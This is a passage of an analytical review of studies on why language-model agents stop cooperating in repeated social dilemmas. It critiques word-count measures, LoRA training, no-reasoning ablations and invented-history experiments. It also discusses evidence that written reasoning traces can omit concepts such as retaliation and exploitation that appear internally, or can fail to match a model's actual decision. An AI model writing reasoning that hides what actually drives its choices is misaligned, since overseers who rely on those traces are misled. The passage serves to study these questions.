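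The steady rate of defensive words makes that reading less likely to explain how the ratio changed between HL=2 and HL=80. It can't be used to test that reading of the gap between immune and cursed settings at HL=80, because the table of word rates pools them. The gap also exists at every history length, so at least part of it was there before the record was long enough to have an effect. Five of the ten immune settings are Prisoner's Dilemmas, compared with two of the eighteen cursed ones, and different games may call for different vocabulary.

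A deeper objection to classing "punish" and "retaliate" as backward-looking words is that, in a repeated game, the prospect of retaliation is the main reason for a selfish player to cooperate. A model that writes "if I defect, my partner will retaliate" is planning ahead. Liu and colleagues quote a similar trace from Llama-4-Scout in the Traveler's Dilemma as an example of a model that cooperates because it understands the consequences. After eighty cooperative rounds, the model writes that undercutting its partner would "risk disrupting this stable outcome" and that the partner might retaliate in future rounds. Under the paper's word lists, the passage contains one forward-looking word ("future") and four history-following ones ("consistently" twice, "risk" and "retaliate"). Its forward-looking ratio is therefore 0.20, well below the average for the cursed settings.

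### Mentioning defection and cooperating anyway

Liu and colleagues also measured how often defection appears in the models' reasoning traces when eighty rounds are visible. It appeared in up to about 90% of traces from Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Qwen3-30B (an Alibaba model outside the main seven), yet these models still cooperated at high rates. The researchers argue that the three models detect the same bad signals as the others but override them with forward-looking reasoning.

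The result shows that models can cooperate even when defection enters their reasoning. It is weaker evidence that they cooperated despite a record of defections. In three of the four games, Llama-3.3-70B's players had almost no past defections to consider, so when they mentioned defection, they must mostly have been considering what would happen if somebody defected. In the Trust Game, where defections did accumulate, Llama's cooperation collapsed.

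The finding is also a problem for the defensive list, which includes the word "defect". The argument against paranoia relies on the list's words appearing at a steady rate. But if a model can discuss defection in nine traces out of ten and still cooperate, the word indicates the topic of the reasoning and is weak evidence about trust. Any sensible player compares cooperating with defecting before it chooses.

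### Whether written reasoning shows what drives a choice

Even a perfect word list would measure only what models write. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a reasoning trace faithful when it reflects the intermediate information the model relied on to reach its answer. It recommends that researchers who use traces as evidence test for faithfulness and report the result. Liu and colleagues report no such test for their word counts, but their experiments with retrained models and with models that skip the reasoning provide indirect evidence. The next section covers those experiments.

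*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compares when nine open-weight models internally settled on an answer with when the answer appeared in their text. The two points often differed, most commonly because the model had already settled and kept writing. The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, similar to most of those in the memory experiments. A word count gives text written after the decision the same weight as the reasoning that led to it.

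Why a model reasons in writing may also matter. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) distinguishes models trained to reason before answering from ordinary models that do so because the prompt asks them to. It cites several studies in which prompted reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Five of the seven models in the memory experiments are ordinary models.

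More encouragingly, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies in which traces tended to be faithful when the model needed the reasoning to perform the task. It is unclear whether a model needs written reasoning to choose between two moves. Much of this research uses questions with a correct answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites findings that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and reasoning structure, so results from mathematics problems may not hold for social dilemmas. Two studies have looked at games directly.

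Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, had a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model play 250 Prisoner's Dilemmas of 30 rounds each. In each game, the model played against one of five simple programs, such as one that always defects or one that plays tit for tat, and could see the last ten rounds. The researchers cut its reasoning off after every sentence, asked it two multiple-choice questions about what kind of opponent it faced and what it would do, and measured the probability it assigned to each answer.

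The model's belief about the opponent usually settled before its choice of move. The belief typically settled 29% of the way through the text against the program that always defects, and 88% against tit for tat. The choice of move typically settled at 98%. In this game, the model doesn't seem to have chosen a move first and added the reasoning afterwards.

Those beliefs are some evidence against the claim that suspicion plays little part. Against tit for tat, as mutual defections gradually filled the visible record, the model increasingly mistook its partner for one that always defects, although tit for tat would have returned its cooperation. The average probability it gave to its partner playing tit for tat fell from 0.56 in the first ten rounds to 0.43 in the last ten, while its probability of defecting rose from 0.55 to 0.73. When it identified tit for tat correctly, it tended to cooperate.

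The model is wrong about its partner, but not necessarily paranoid. Ten rounds of mutual defection look the same whether the partner plays tit for tat or always defects, so the visible record could sometimes justify the mistake. However, in 94.6% of the rounds against tit for tat that ended with the wrong identification, the right one had appeared earlier in the reasoning. Tirapongprasert and colleagues kept the number of visible rounds at ten, so they didn't test the effect of a longer record. They do show that a pair can remain stuck in defection because one side has misjudged how the other would respond.

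The researchers also used a technique that translates a model's internal activity into the words it is inclined to produce, and searched the results for groups of related words. In 70.6% of rounds, words for punishment and retaliation appeared internally but not in the written reasoning. The figure was 73.9% for words about exploitation, 96.9% for a group including "vulnerable", "sucker" and "naive", and only 2.4% for words about reciprocity and forgiveness.

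If other models also write down nearly all of their friendly concepts and leave out most of the hostile ones, a paranoia ratio based on written words will be too low. The ratio could still be used to detect a trend if the bias were the same at every history length, but nobody has checked whether it is. Among the internal words, exploitation came up least against the program that always defects and more often against the one that always cooperates, which the model was exploiting. At least some of the time, then, "exploit" probably reflected an opportunity rather than a fear.

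In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language models play Texas Hold'em and checked whether they made the move they had announced. A program that searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise" found a mismatch in 26.4% of the decisions it could read from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. When the model had to put its decision on a labelled line, the mismatch fell to 0.7%. The search program had often picked up options that the model mentioned only in passing. Counting "betray" or "cooperate" in free text risks the same error.

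Haiku's decisions didn't always follow from its reasoning. Wang had the model write down its estimated chance of winning, the price of staying in the hand, the rule for combining them, and its decision. In about a third of the mistakes that Wang could classify, the estimates were plausible and the rule was correct, but the decision didn't follow from them. In one hand, the model should have raised under the rule, but it only called because its cards had only "marginal strength". Of 218 such mistakes, 99.5% were too cautious. Instructing the model to apply the rule mechanically and leave out qualifications reduced these mistakes from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

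A model in a social dilemma could fail in the same way. It might predict that its partner will reciprocate, conclude that cooperation yields more over many rounds, and still defect because that seems safer. Its trace would contain many words about the future, and neither low trust nor a short horizon would explain the defection. This failure is probably more common in some models than others, since the same kind of error accounted for only 8% of the classifiable mistakes of DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model trained to reason.

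### Rating expectations and horizons separately

A better analysis would rate suspicion and planning separately rather than on one scale. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) came closer to this in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, which ran tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They took a random tenth of the 31,949 explanations that language models gave for their moves and had two other language models rate each one. The raters judged whether the player referred to the remaining rounds or the chance of the game ending (explicitly, implicitly or not at all), and whether it formed a hypothesis about what kind of opponent it faced. The two raters agreed well beyond chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement.

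One quoted explanation shows why an agent's time horizon and its expectations of its opponent should be rated separately. A Gemini model writes that its opponent has defected twice and cooperated once, and that the game has a 25% chance of ending after each round. It then writes that it will maximise its points "in the short term" and that the opponent will probably defect as well. The explanation therefore gives both a short horizon and a low expectation of cooperation as reasons for one defection. Separate ratings can record both reasons, but a single ratio can't, and neither can a score for how positive the text sounds, which researchers have used on another group of Gemini agents.

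These ratings still stop short of what the dispute needs. They record whether a player thought about its opponent, which an optimist and a pessimist both do, and whether it mentioned the horizon, which a player can do in order to dismiss it. A scheme built for this question would have raters extract the following from each trace:

- what the player expects its partner to do next
- how likely it thinks the partner is to answer a cooperative move with cooperation
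- how many later rounds it takes into account
- whether it compares the options or only repeats the record

The raters shouldn't see the final move or the history length, since either could bias them. Liu and colleagues already had some of the tools for this rating. When they selected traces for training a model, they had Llama-3.3-70B score 12,000 of them from 0 to 10 for forward-looking content, among other qualities. But they tied that score to a list of forward-looking and reactive words, and they didn't score what a player expected of its partner.

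Many traces will not include a player's estimate of how its partner will respond or the number of rounds it is considering. Researchers could use Wang's labelled lines to have each player state both before it chooses. Whether a peace offer is worthwhile depends on these two numbers, so researchers could use them to tell whether a defection follows from low expectations or from a short horizon. If a player writes "10%" and "50 rounds", which make the offer well worth making, and still defects, the defection has some other cause.

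Asking for a number of rounds may prompt a model to think ahead, so some players should choose without the extra lines, for comparison. The experiment should also test whether the stated numbers affect the model's move, for example by changing "10%" to "60%" in the middle of a trace and letting the model continue from there.

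## Training agents to reason about the future, and removing their reasoning

Word counts can show that agents write less about the future when they stop cooperating, but can't show that this is why they stop. Liu and colleagues therefore changed the agents' reasoning. They trained one model on examples of forward-looking reasoning to see whether it would cooperate more. In another experiment, they told all seven models to choose their moves without writing any reasoning.

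### From 12,000 traces to 1,751

The training used a LoRA adapter, a small trainable addition to a model whose original parameters stay frozen. The researchers attached it to Mistral-7B, which had cooperated less with a longer record in all four games. The adapter learned to imitate traces that six models had written while playing the Public Goods Game. The researchers selected those traces as follows:

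1. They searched for forward-looking phrases such as "future" and "mutual benefit", and dropped the 28% or so of traces that had none.
2. They drew 12,000 of the remaining traces at random, balanced across the six models and seven history lengths.
3. Llama-3.3-70B scored each trace from 0 to 10 for forward-looking content, logical coherence and how specifically it discussed the history. Traces needed at least 9, 9 and 7, and 5,124 passed.
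4. In case the scoring had been too generous, they kept only traces with more forward-looking words than reactive ones. This left 4,285.
5. They allowed no more than three traces with the same first 50 characters, so that the model wouldn't just learn a stock opening. This left 1,843.
6. They set aside 92 traces to monitor the training and used the other 1,751 to train the adapter.

Training weighted each trace by the product of its scores for forward-looking content and specificity, divided by 100. A trace with two 10s had a weight of 1, and one that had barely passed, with a 9 and a 7, had a weight of 0.63.

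The selection did not depend on whether the player had contributed or kept its point. Liu and colleagues wanted to teach a way of reasoning and see whether cooperation followed.

### Cooperation before and after training

The table gives Mistral-7B's cooperation rate, in percent, with and without the adapter. In every game, including the Trust Game, both players were copies of the same version of the model.

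| Game | HL=2, before → after | HL=80, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 96.9 → 100.0 | 85.3 → 100.0 |
| Public Goods Game | 74.9 → 99.9 | 50.3 → 99.9 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 25.2 → 71.0 | 16.6 → 95.9 |
| Trust Game | 37.8 → 92.1 | 34.8 → 100.0 |

With eighty visible rounds, cooperation rose by between 15 and 79 percentage points. Three of the four games were not used in training. Liu and colleagues argue that the adapter must have changed how the model reasons, since memorised moves from one game would be little use in another. They conclude that weak forward-looking reasoning is one cause of the collapse. The model's other abilities stayed roughly the same after training. Its score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 33.0% to 35.4%, and its scores on three tests of knowledge and programming fell by less than a point each.

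The Traveler's Dilemma provides the best evidence that the model learned more than to write "A0", the label of the cooperative move in the training game. In the Traveler's Dilemma, A0 is the lowest claim and only A3 counts as cooperation, so a model that had learned only the label would have stopped cooperating. The trained model cooperated 96% of the time, although at some shorter history lengths (HL=5, 20 and 40), one or two of the eight runs ended with the players undercutting each other.

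The other two untrained games, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Trust Game, are weaker evidence. Liu and colleagues write that the Prisoner's Dilemma used labels the adapter had never seen, but in the prompts in their appendix, players in both games choose between A0 and A1, with A0 as the cooperative move. A habit of writing "A0" would be enough to explain the near-perfect cooperation in either game.

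### Planning, trust or a habit of cooperating

Of the traces selected for forward-looking style, 98% ended in cooperation, whereas the seven models cooperated in about 60% of their decisions in the Public Goods Game, averaged over all history lengths. The selection ignored the moves but still removed nearly all the defections. If the 98% holds for the final training set, the adapter learned from about 1,716 examples of cooperation and 35 of defection. Training on these examples may have taught Mistral-7B to cooperate whatever happens and to add suitable reasoning. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their design reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

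They also treat the 98% as a sign of how closely forward-looking reasoning and cooperation are linked, but the selection helped create that link by favouring traces with phrases such as "mutual cooperation" and penalising words such as "exploit" and "risk". A player might reason that its partners have ignored ten peace offers and would exploit it for the next fifty rounds if it made more. That player is planning, and may well be right, but its trace would probably fail the word check. The adapter therefore learned from planning that was optimistic about cooperation.

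Planning and trust are hard to separate in one of the paper's examples. After a defection in the Public Goods Game, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B decides to contribute again because this could "signal to Player 3 that cooperation is possible and beneficial for everyone". It chooses this move for its effect on later rounds, but it also assumes that Player 3 may respond. In the earlier calculation, a peace offer is worth making if q × H is greater than 1. Training a model to reason this way could have raised H (the number of later rounds the agent considers), q (the chance it gives the offer of succeeding), or both.

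The size of the improvement also suggests a general increase in cooperation more than a repair of lost planning. Without the adapter, Mistral-7B's cooperation fell by an average of 12 points between HL=2 and HL=80. The adapter raised it by 52 points at HL=80, and by 32 points even at HL=2, where the record is very short. In the Trust Game, the longer record had lowered cooperation by 3 points, and the adapter raised it by 65. On average, a longer record had reduced cooperation less in Mistral-7B than in five of the other six models, so it was an odd choice for testing whether the adapter could reverse that loss. Llama-3.3-70B would have been a harder test in the Trust Game, where its cooperation fell from 51% to 7%.

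In self-play, both players had the adapter and nearly always cooperated, so their eighty visible rounds contained very few defections. The results therefore show that trained players can avoid building up a long record of defections, but not how they would behave if they were given one.

Even if the adapter taught only planning, it wouldn't follow that Mistral-7B had stopped cooperating because it planned less. For example, an agent that looks 50 rounds ahead and thinks a peace offer has a 10% chance of success has a q × H of 5. If a bad record cuts that chance to 1.5%, q × H falls to 0.75 and the agent defects, only because it has become more suspicious. If training then makes it look 99 rounds ahead, q × H rises to about 1.5 and it cooperates again, though it is as suspicious as before.

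A smaller problem is that the "before" figures match those from the main experiment, which ran on Cloudflare's servers, while the trained model ran on different software. The difference in software is unlikely to explain a rise of 65 points, but running the untrained model on the same software would have been an easy check.

### Comparisons that could separate the three

Liu and colleagues don't report any of the comparisons in this table. The predictions are reasoned from the definitions used so far.

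| Comparison | If the adapter taught planning | If it taught something else |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model plays a program that always defects | It makes some peace offers, then gives up | It keeps cooperating, which points to an unconditional habit |
| A second adapter learns from trusting but short-sighted traces | The second adapter helps much less | It helps as much, so trust is enough |
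| A third adapter learns cooperative moves with no reasoning | The third adapter helps much less | It helps as much, so the moves are enough |

Playing against a program that always defects is the easiest of these to do, since it needs no new training. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player that makes ten peace offers and then defects for the remaining 490 rounds earns 49,000 points against this program, while one that cooperates for all 500 rounds earns nothing. An agent that understands long-run payoffs should notice the difference, particularly when it is instructed to maximise them.

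A trusting but short-sighted trace might read: "The others contributed last time and probably will again, so I'll do my share." Here the agent expresses confidence in its partners but doesn't consider any later round. For a fair comparison, these traces should come from the same game and models, and 98% of them should also end in cooperation.

Training on forward-looking traces that end in defection would also help. The 4,285 traces that passed the word check may include fewer than a hundred of these, so the researchers would have to produce more, for example by having models play stubborn partners. An adapter trained on an even mix of cooperation and defection could teach planning without teaching a preferred move. If it still increased cooperation in games where cooperation is the better strategy, and reduced it in games where it isn't, that would be good evidence for the paper's explanation.

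### Choosing a move without explaining it

In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced the request for reasoning with an instruction to output only the move, and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. The table shows the four largest increases in cooperation at HL=80, followed by all four decreases.

| Model and game | With written reasoning (%) | Without (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, Trust Game | 6.9 | 100.0 |
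| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Traveler's Dilemma | 8.0 | 85.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Traveler's Dilemma | 35.3 | 100.0 |
| Mistral-7B, Public Goods Game | 50.3 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Public Goods Game | 53.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B, Traveler's Dilemma | 100.0 | 66.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Trust Game | 9.5 | 0.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Trust Game | 7.3 | 1.6 |

The researchers conclude that written reasoning makes the memory curse worse. They suggest that models use it to list past defections, which makes another defection easier to justify.

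To support this, the paper reports the game in which reasoning reduced each model's cooperation the most. It argues that an average would hide the effect, because some models cooperate 100% of the time in the easier games with or without reasoning. That concern is reasonable, but this choice also leaves out the cases where reasoning helped. Across all 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation at HL=80 was higher without reasoning in 17, lower in 4 and the same in 7. Average cooperation was 50% with reasoning and 60% without, but the median difference was under 3 points, because a few very large effects account for most of the gap.

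The averages at HL=2 better support the paper's claim that reasoning amplifies the effect of a bad history. With a record this short, the average was 77% with reasoning and 75% without, so reasoning made little overall difference. The gap widened as the record grew, as one would expect if the claim is right.

The individual cases are less clear. Without reasoning, Llama-3.3-70B's players in the Trust Game cooperated in every round at HL=80, so they saw a record of pure cooperation, while players with reasoning saw mostly defection. The 93-point difference therefore doesn't measure how reasoning changes a model's response to the same history. About half of the difference was already present at HL=2, where Llama cooperated 51% of the time with reasoning and 100% without. Reasoning may have led to the early defections, and the long record may then have sustained them. To separate these effects,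 an experimenter could give Llama the same eighty-round history with and without asking it to reason.

Gemma-3-12B in the Public Goods Game is the clearest counterexample to Liu and colleagues' view that models have an intuitive tendency to cooperate that reasoning can override. Without reasoning, Gemma never contributed at either HL=80 or HL=0, so the long record can't be the reason. Its default in this game seems to be to keep its point, and reasoning got it to contribute about half the time.

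(The results at HL=3 are strange. Gemma's cooperation in this game without reasoning is 0% at HL=2, 79% at HL=3 and 0% at HL=5. Llama-4-Scout's in the Traveler's Dilemma is 1%, 99% and 0%. In both cases the middle figure is close to the result with reasoning, so some of these runs may have used the wrong prompt. The researchers don't comment on it. The comparisons between HL=2 and HL=80 don't depend on these runs.)

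The results of the two interventions are also hard to explain together. Removing all of the agents' written reasoning completely restored cooperation in some cases, which shouldn't happen if agents stop cooperating because they no longer reason about the future. One possible explanation is that many models cooperate by default but stop when their reasoning dwells on past defections. That may well be true, but then the reasoning about past defections causes the collapse, and a loss of forward-looking intent is no longer needed to explain it.

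### Whether the GPT-OSS models stopped reasoning

OpenAI trained its two GPT-OSS models to reason before they answer. An instruction not to explain might keep reasoning out of their answers without stopping them from reasoning first. Liu and colleagues don't report whether these models still reasoned, so it is unclear whether the experiment removed their reasoning.

Their results give some reason to doubt it. The table averages cooperation rates over the four games.

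| Models | With written reasoning, HL=2 → HL=80 | Without, HL=2 → HL=80 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B | 71% → 19% | 74% → 25% |
| The other five | 80% → 62% | 76% → 75% |

The GPT-OSS models lost about 50 points whether or not they had to explain themselves. The other five lost 17 points with reasoning and about 1 point without. (That last figure is flattering, because it includes Llama-4-Scout's rise from 1% to 67% in the Traveler's Dilemma, where the runs differed wildly. If we leave that combination out, the losses are about 18 points and 5.)

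This pattern would be expected if the GPT-OSS models had continued to reason out of view. It would also fit if they are more sensitive to a bad record than the other models, regardless of how they choose their moves. The researchers could probably find out by checking how much text each model generated before its move. If the GPT-OSS models were still reasoning, their results should be excluded from the comparison, which would strengthen the case that reasoning drives the memory curse in the remaining models.

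### What a decline without reasoning would mean

A model that chooses immediately hasn't assessed its partner or worked out future payoffs in writing, but it can still continue the pattern of moves in the record. If it still cooperates less as the record contains more defections, pattern copying becomes a more plausible explanation.

Llama-4-Scout, an ordinary model, shows such a decline in two games. Without reasoning, its cooperation fell from 99.6% at HL=2 to 69.7% at HL=80 in the Public Goods Game, and from 42.7% to 10.2% in the Trust Game. Copying could also explain why other models cooperated all the time, since an agent that copies a long record of cooperation will keep cooperating.

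Copying also fits the instability of some results, since whichever move is more common early in a run would tend to dominate the rest of it. Mistral-7B's cooperation in the Trust Game at HL=80 had a standard deviation of 39 points across three runs without reasoning, and 0.2 points with it.

None of this rules out the other explanations. A model can process information about payoffs and partners without writing it down, so it may still plan or distrust its partner when it shows no reasoning. Simple retaliation would also produce long runs of defection. To separate retaliation from one kind of copying, an experimenter could show the model eighty invented rounds in which it always cooperated and its partner always defected. A model that copies its own past moves should cooperate again, while one that retaliates should defect.

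### Reasoning and selfishness in other experiments

Earlier studies had found that models built to reason can be less cooperative. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) started with a one-round, four-player Public Goods Game. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. When they made it reason in five or six steps, its contributions fell by about 60%, and with fifteen steps it contributed 33% of the time. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and choose again had a similar effect.

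In one example, the last of GPT-4o's five steps was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". The game's instructions hadn't mentioned self-interest, so GPT-4o seems to have added that goal itself when it broke the problem into steps. Such a goal would plausibly lead to defection.

Li and Shirado then compared four pairs of models, each with one version that reasons at length and one that doesn't. The table includes their Prisoner's Dilemma, which has the same payoffs as the one in the memory experiments, and their Dictator Game. In the Dictator Game, a player decides how many of its 100 points to give to a partner who starts with none and has no decision to make.

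| Without → with extended reasoning | Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Average gift in the Dictator Game |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 49.6 → 42.0 |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 47.3 → 29.7 |
| DeepSeek's V3 → R1 | 3% → 0% | 48.8 → 27.6 |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet → the same with extended thinking | 100% → 96% | 41.0 → 32.1 |

Cooperation fell very sharply in the OpenAI and Google models, but not in every model. Claude still cooperated 96% of the time with extended thinking, and DeepSeek-V3 hardly ever cooperated to begin with. These models are also old by 2026 standards.

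*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar divide in repeated play. Groups of seven agents played a Public Goods Game for 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round to keep or contribute, and chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and a group without that option. The prompts set no goal, and agents could see what had happened in the last five rounds.

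Llama-3.3-70B contributed an average of 18.7 tokens per round, and the other three ordinary models contributed between 13.7 and 14.9. The five reasoning models and settings contributed between 5.4 and 12.6. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed the least, giving 5 tokens or fewer in 69% of its decisions, and its contributions eventually fell to zero. Despite contributing less than Llama, it also earned less, at 39.8 tokens per round compared with 46.8.

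More reasoning didn't always reduce cooperation, however. OpenAI's o3-mini has three levels of reasoning effort, and its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at the lowest to 11.1 at the middle and 12.6 at the highest. The researchers could afford only one run at the highest level, so the last figure is uncertain. Still, the rise is a reason for caution when comparing two different models, because the comparison mixes the effect of reasoning with every other difference in their training.

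### Fear or calculated gain

A model may defect because it expects its partner to exploit it, or because it has calculated that it will score higher by exploiting its partner. The Dictator Game helps distinguish these motives because the partner has no decision to make. Reasoning reduced gifts in all four pairs of models, which an expectation of exploitation can't explain. But o1's average gift fell by only 8 points, while its cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell by 79 percentage points, so a general loss of generosity probably doesn't fully explain the drop in cooperation.

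In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns more whatever the partner does, so a model can choose it without distrusting anyone. It isn't neglecting the future either, because Li and Shirado told their models only that future interaction was uncertain. They didn't ask what the models expected of their partners, so some fear may have been involved, but calculated gain is enough to explain the result.

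The researchers also tested whether models would give up their own points to punish selfish players. When a player had taken points from somebody else, GPT-4o gave up 6 points to remove 30 from the offender in 98% of trials, and o1 did so in 59%. The lower giving and lower punishment would both make sense if the model had become more careful with its own points. But the reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Claude punished more in two of the three punishment games.

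Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o and o1 play together for ten rounds in groups of four. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o started at 95% cooperation and o1 at about 20%. The group's cooperation eventually fell below 50% as GPT-4o became less cooperative, even though o1 became more cooperative. o1's defection wasn't purely mechanical, since a player concerned only with the current round would have kept exploiting GPT-4o.

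Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues come closer to measuring the two motives. They had GPT-4o sort the agents' stated reasons into categories, with separate ones for maximising payoff, free-riding and risk aversion. Agents whose cooperation collapsed were 32 percentage points more likely than increasingly cooperative agents to appeal to Nash equilibrium, 28 points more likely to say they would benefit from others' contributions without contributing, and 27 points more likely to prefer the simpler option. The large differences that the researchers describe don't include risk aversion. The agents gave these reasons alongside their decisions, and the reasons may not reflect how they actually decided.

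One of o1-mini's explanations shows that gain and suspicion can overlap. The model wrote that others had usually contributed about 10 tokens and that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff", so its explanation clearly wasn't based on a fear that the others would contribute nothing. But it also wrote that their contributions were unlikely to rise without the threat or incentive of sanctions. This is a low expectation that generosity would be reciprocated, which counts as suspicion under the definition used here.

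The memory experiments also provide some evidence on this. In the Trust Game, fear should mostly affect investors, while calculated gain should mostly affect trustees, who earn 10 extra points by keeping the returns from an investment.

How often each role cooperated can be estimated from the average payoffs, using the same rough method as for Gemma. Without written reasoning, Llama-3.3-70B's investors always invested and its trustees always shared when they could see two rounds. With reasoning, investors still invested about 70% of the time, but trustees shared only about 32% of the time. At HL=80, the figures were roughly 11% and 3%. So when the record was short, reasoning reduced cooperation most in the role with the most to gain from defecting. Investors may have invested less later because trustees kept taking the money, in which case their pessimism would have been accurate. Liu and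 colleagues could check this directly by reporting the two roles separately.

But calculated gain can't fully explain why cooperation collapses over a long game. With a 99% chance of another round, a selfish player that plans well has good reason to cooperate if it expects others to reciprocate. The newer models that Tewolde and colleagues tested often recognised this, but repetition produced much less cooperation when the partners changed. A selfish planner would behave this way because a new partner has less chance to return a favour, but so would an agent that distrusts strangers. If a selfish agent defects in a long game with the same partner, we still need to know whether it doubts that its partner will reciprocate or has stopped considering later rounds.

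Their most effective remedies don't show whether agents defect out of fear or for gain either. One was a mediator that could choose moves for the players who delegated to it. If the mediator cooperates only when both players delegate, neither can exploit the other, so a frightened player and a greedy one would both have reason to delegate.

Changing one payoff at a time would be more informative. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, a lone defector earns 300 points and a lone cooperator earns 0. If the experimenter cut the lone defector's payoff to 150, defecting against a cooperator would earn less than the 200 points from mutual cooperation. In a single round, an agent should then defect only if it thinks its partner is less than two-thirds likely to cooperate. If the lone defector instead got the original 300 and the lone cooperator got 150, cooperating would be the better reply to a defector,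 and an agent should defect only if it thinks its partner is more than one-third likely to cooperate. An agent that defects in the first version and cooperates in the second is acting as if it expects its partner to defect. An agent that does the opposite expects its partner to cooperate and intends to exploit it.

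## Changing what players remember

An experimenter can also leave the payoffs alone and change what players see of past rounds. Liu and colleagues did this by replacing real rounds with invented ones, a method they call memory sanitization, and by pairing players who could see different numbers of rounds.

### Seventy-eight invented rounds

In the Trust Game, Liu and colleagues showed players a history of 80 rounds but made up all except the most recent ones. In each invented round, both players cooperated and earned 10 points. Five models played three games of 500 rounds at each setting. The table gives cooperation rates in percent. For comparison, the last column has the ordinary HL=2 results, where players see two real rounds and nothing else.

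| Model | All 80 real | Last 40 real | Last 20 real | Last 2 real | Ordinary HL=2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9 | 31.6 | 53.8 | 97.4 | 50.8 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2.2 | 11.6 | 45.6 | 87.9 | 45.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5 | 10.6 | 24.8 | 84.0 | 51.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8 | 28.5 | 29.8 | 45.4 | 37.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4 | 13.5 | 18.4 | 36.3 | 28.7 |

When only two of the 80 rounds that players saw were real, cooperation rose in every model. So length alone doesn't cause the collapse, and Liu and colleagues are right that the record's content matters. Length could still make the effect of bad content worse. To test that, they would need records of different lengths with the same share of defections.

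Players with the invented record also cooperated more than ordinary HL=2 players, by 8 to 47 percentage points, although both groups saw only two real rounds. The invented rounds raised cooperation this far because they gave players a long history of cooperation as well as removing the harm done by old defections. Removing that harm alone should have returned cooperation to roughly the HL=2 level. Replacing the invented rounds with neutral filler, such as 78 rounds of an unrelated game, would show how much of the recovery comes from removing the defections.

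The recovery doesn't explain why the models had stopped cooperating, because every explanation predicts it. A suspicious agent now sees a partner that has cooperated at least 78 times, and an agent that was right to be pessimistic no longer has reason to be. An agent that had stopped planning sees what mutual cooperation earns, which may lead it to consider later rounds again. An agent that copies past moves now has cooperative ones to copy.

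The settings in between are a better test, at least of pattern copying. When the last 20 rounds are real, at least 60 of the 80 visible rounds show mutual cooperation, so an agent that repeats the most common action should cooperate every time. Instead, the five models cooperated between 18% and 54% of the time, and Mistral-7B cooperated slightly less with 40 invented rounds than with none. Copying could still explain these results if the models copy mostly from the latest rounds. But a suspicious agent would also give the latest rounds more weight, since a partner that cooperates for 60 rounds and then starts defecting has probably changed its strategy.

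It is also unclear how much forgiveness was involved. Llama-3.3-70B's players cooperated 97% of the time, so the two real rounds they saw rarely contained a defection.

### Adding defections to the invented record

In a variant for the Traveler's Dilemma, Liu and colleagues put defections into the invented rounds. They drew the claims from the mix that the models had actually made, but changed each 3 to 2 and each 4 to 5. With two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 41.8% of the time when the invented rounds were purely cooperative and 3.1% when they were mixed. Cooperation fell from 52.4% to 28.8% for Mistral-7B, and only from 99.0% to 94.5% for Gemma-3-12B.

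Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout stayed at about 100% with either record. Liu and colleagues contrast these "immune" models with the susceptible ones, but both had almost always claimed 5, so a record built from their own mix of claims would have contained almost no defections. Giving every model the same mix would be a fairer test.

As in the main experiment, Gemma's results in this game vary widely between runs. Replacing two of its 80 real rounds with cooperative ones seemed to raise cooperation from 35% to 82%, but replacing ten raised it only to 48%. The standard deviation with ten replaced was 48 points, so the difference between the two results is probably chance.

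An experimenter could learn more by keeping the number of defections fixed and changing how the partner responds when the player cooperates. In one record, the partner would cooperate after the player's occasional cooperative moves, while in another it would cooperate just as often but never after one of those moves. The last few rounds would be identical. An agent that copies the most common move should act the same way in both cases, and so should one that ignores later rounds. An agent that plans and learns from the record should cooperate after the first record and defect after the second. An agent that defected after both could be either paranoid or short-sighted.

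### Two visible rounds against eighty

In the second experiment, one player in the Trust Game could see 2 rounds and its partner, a copy of the same model, could see 80. The table gives their cooperation rates in percent.

| Model | Player who sees 2 rounds | Player who sees 80 rounds | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 32.3 | 4.2 | 28.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 38.0 | 17.7 | 20.3 |
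| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.2 | 12.9 | 19.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22.3 | 5.3 | 17.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.7 | 30.5 | 10.3 |

The player with the longer record cooperated less in every model. Liu and colleagues call this player the "grudge-holder" and its partner the "forgiver", but these names imply a motive, and the likely motive depends on the payoffs.

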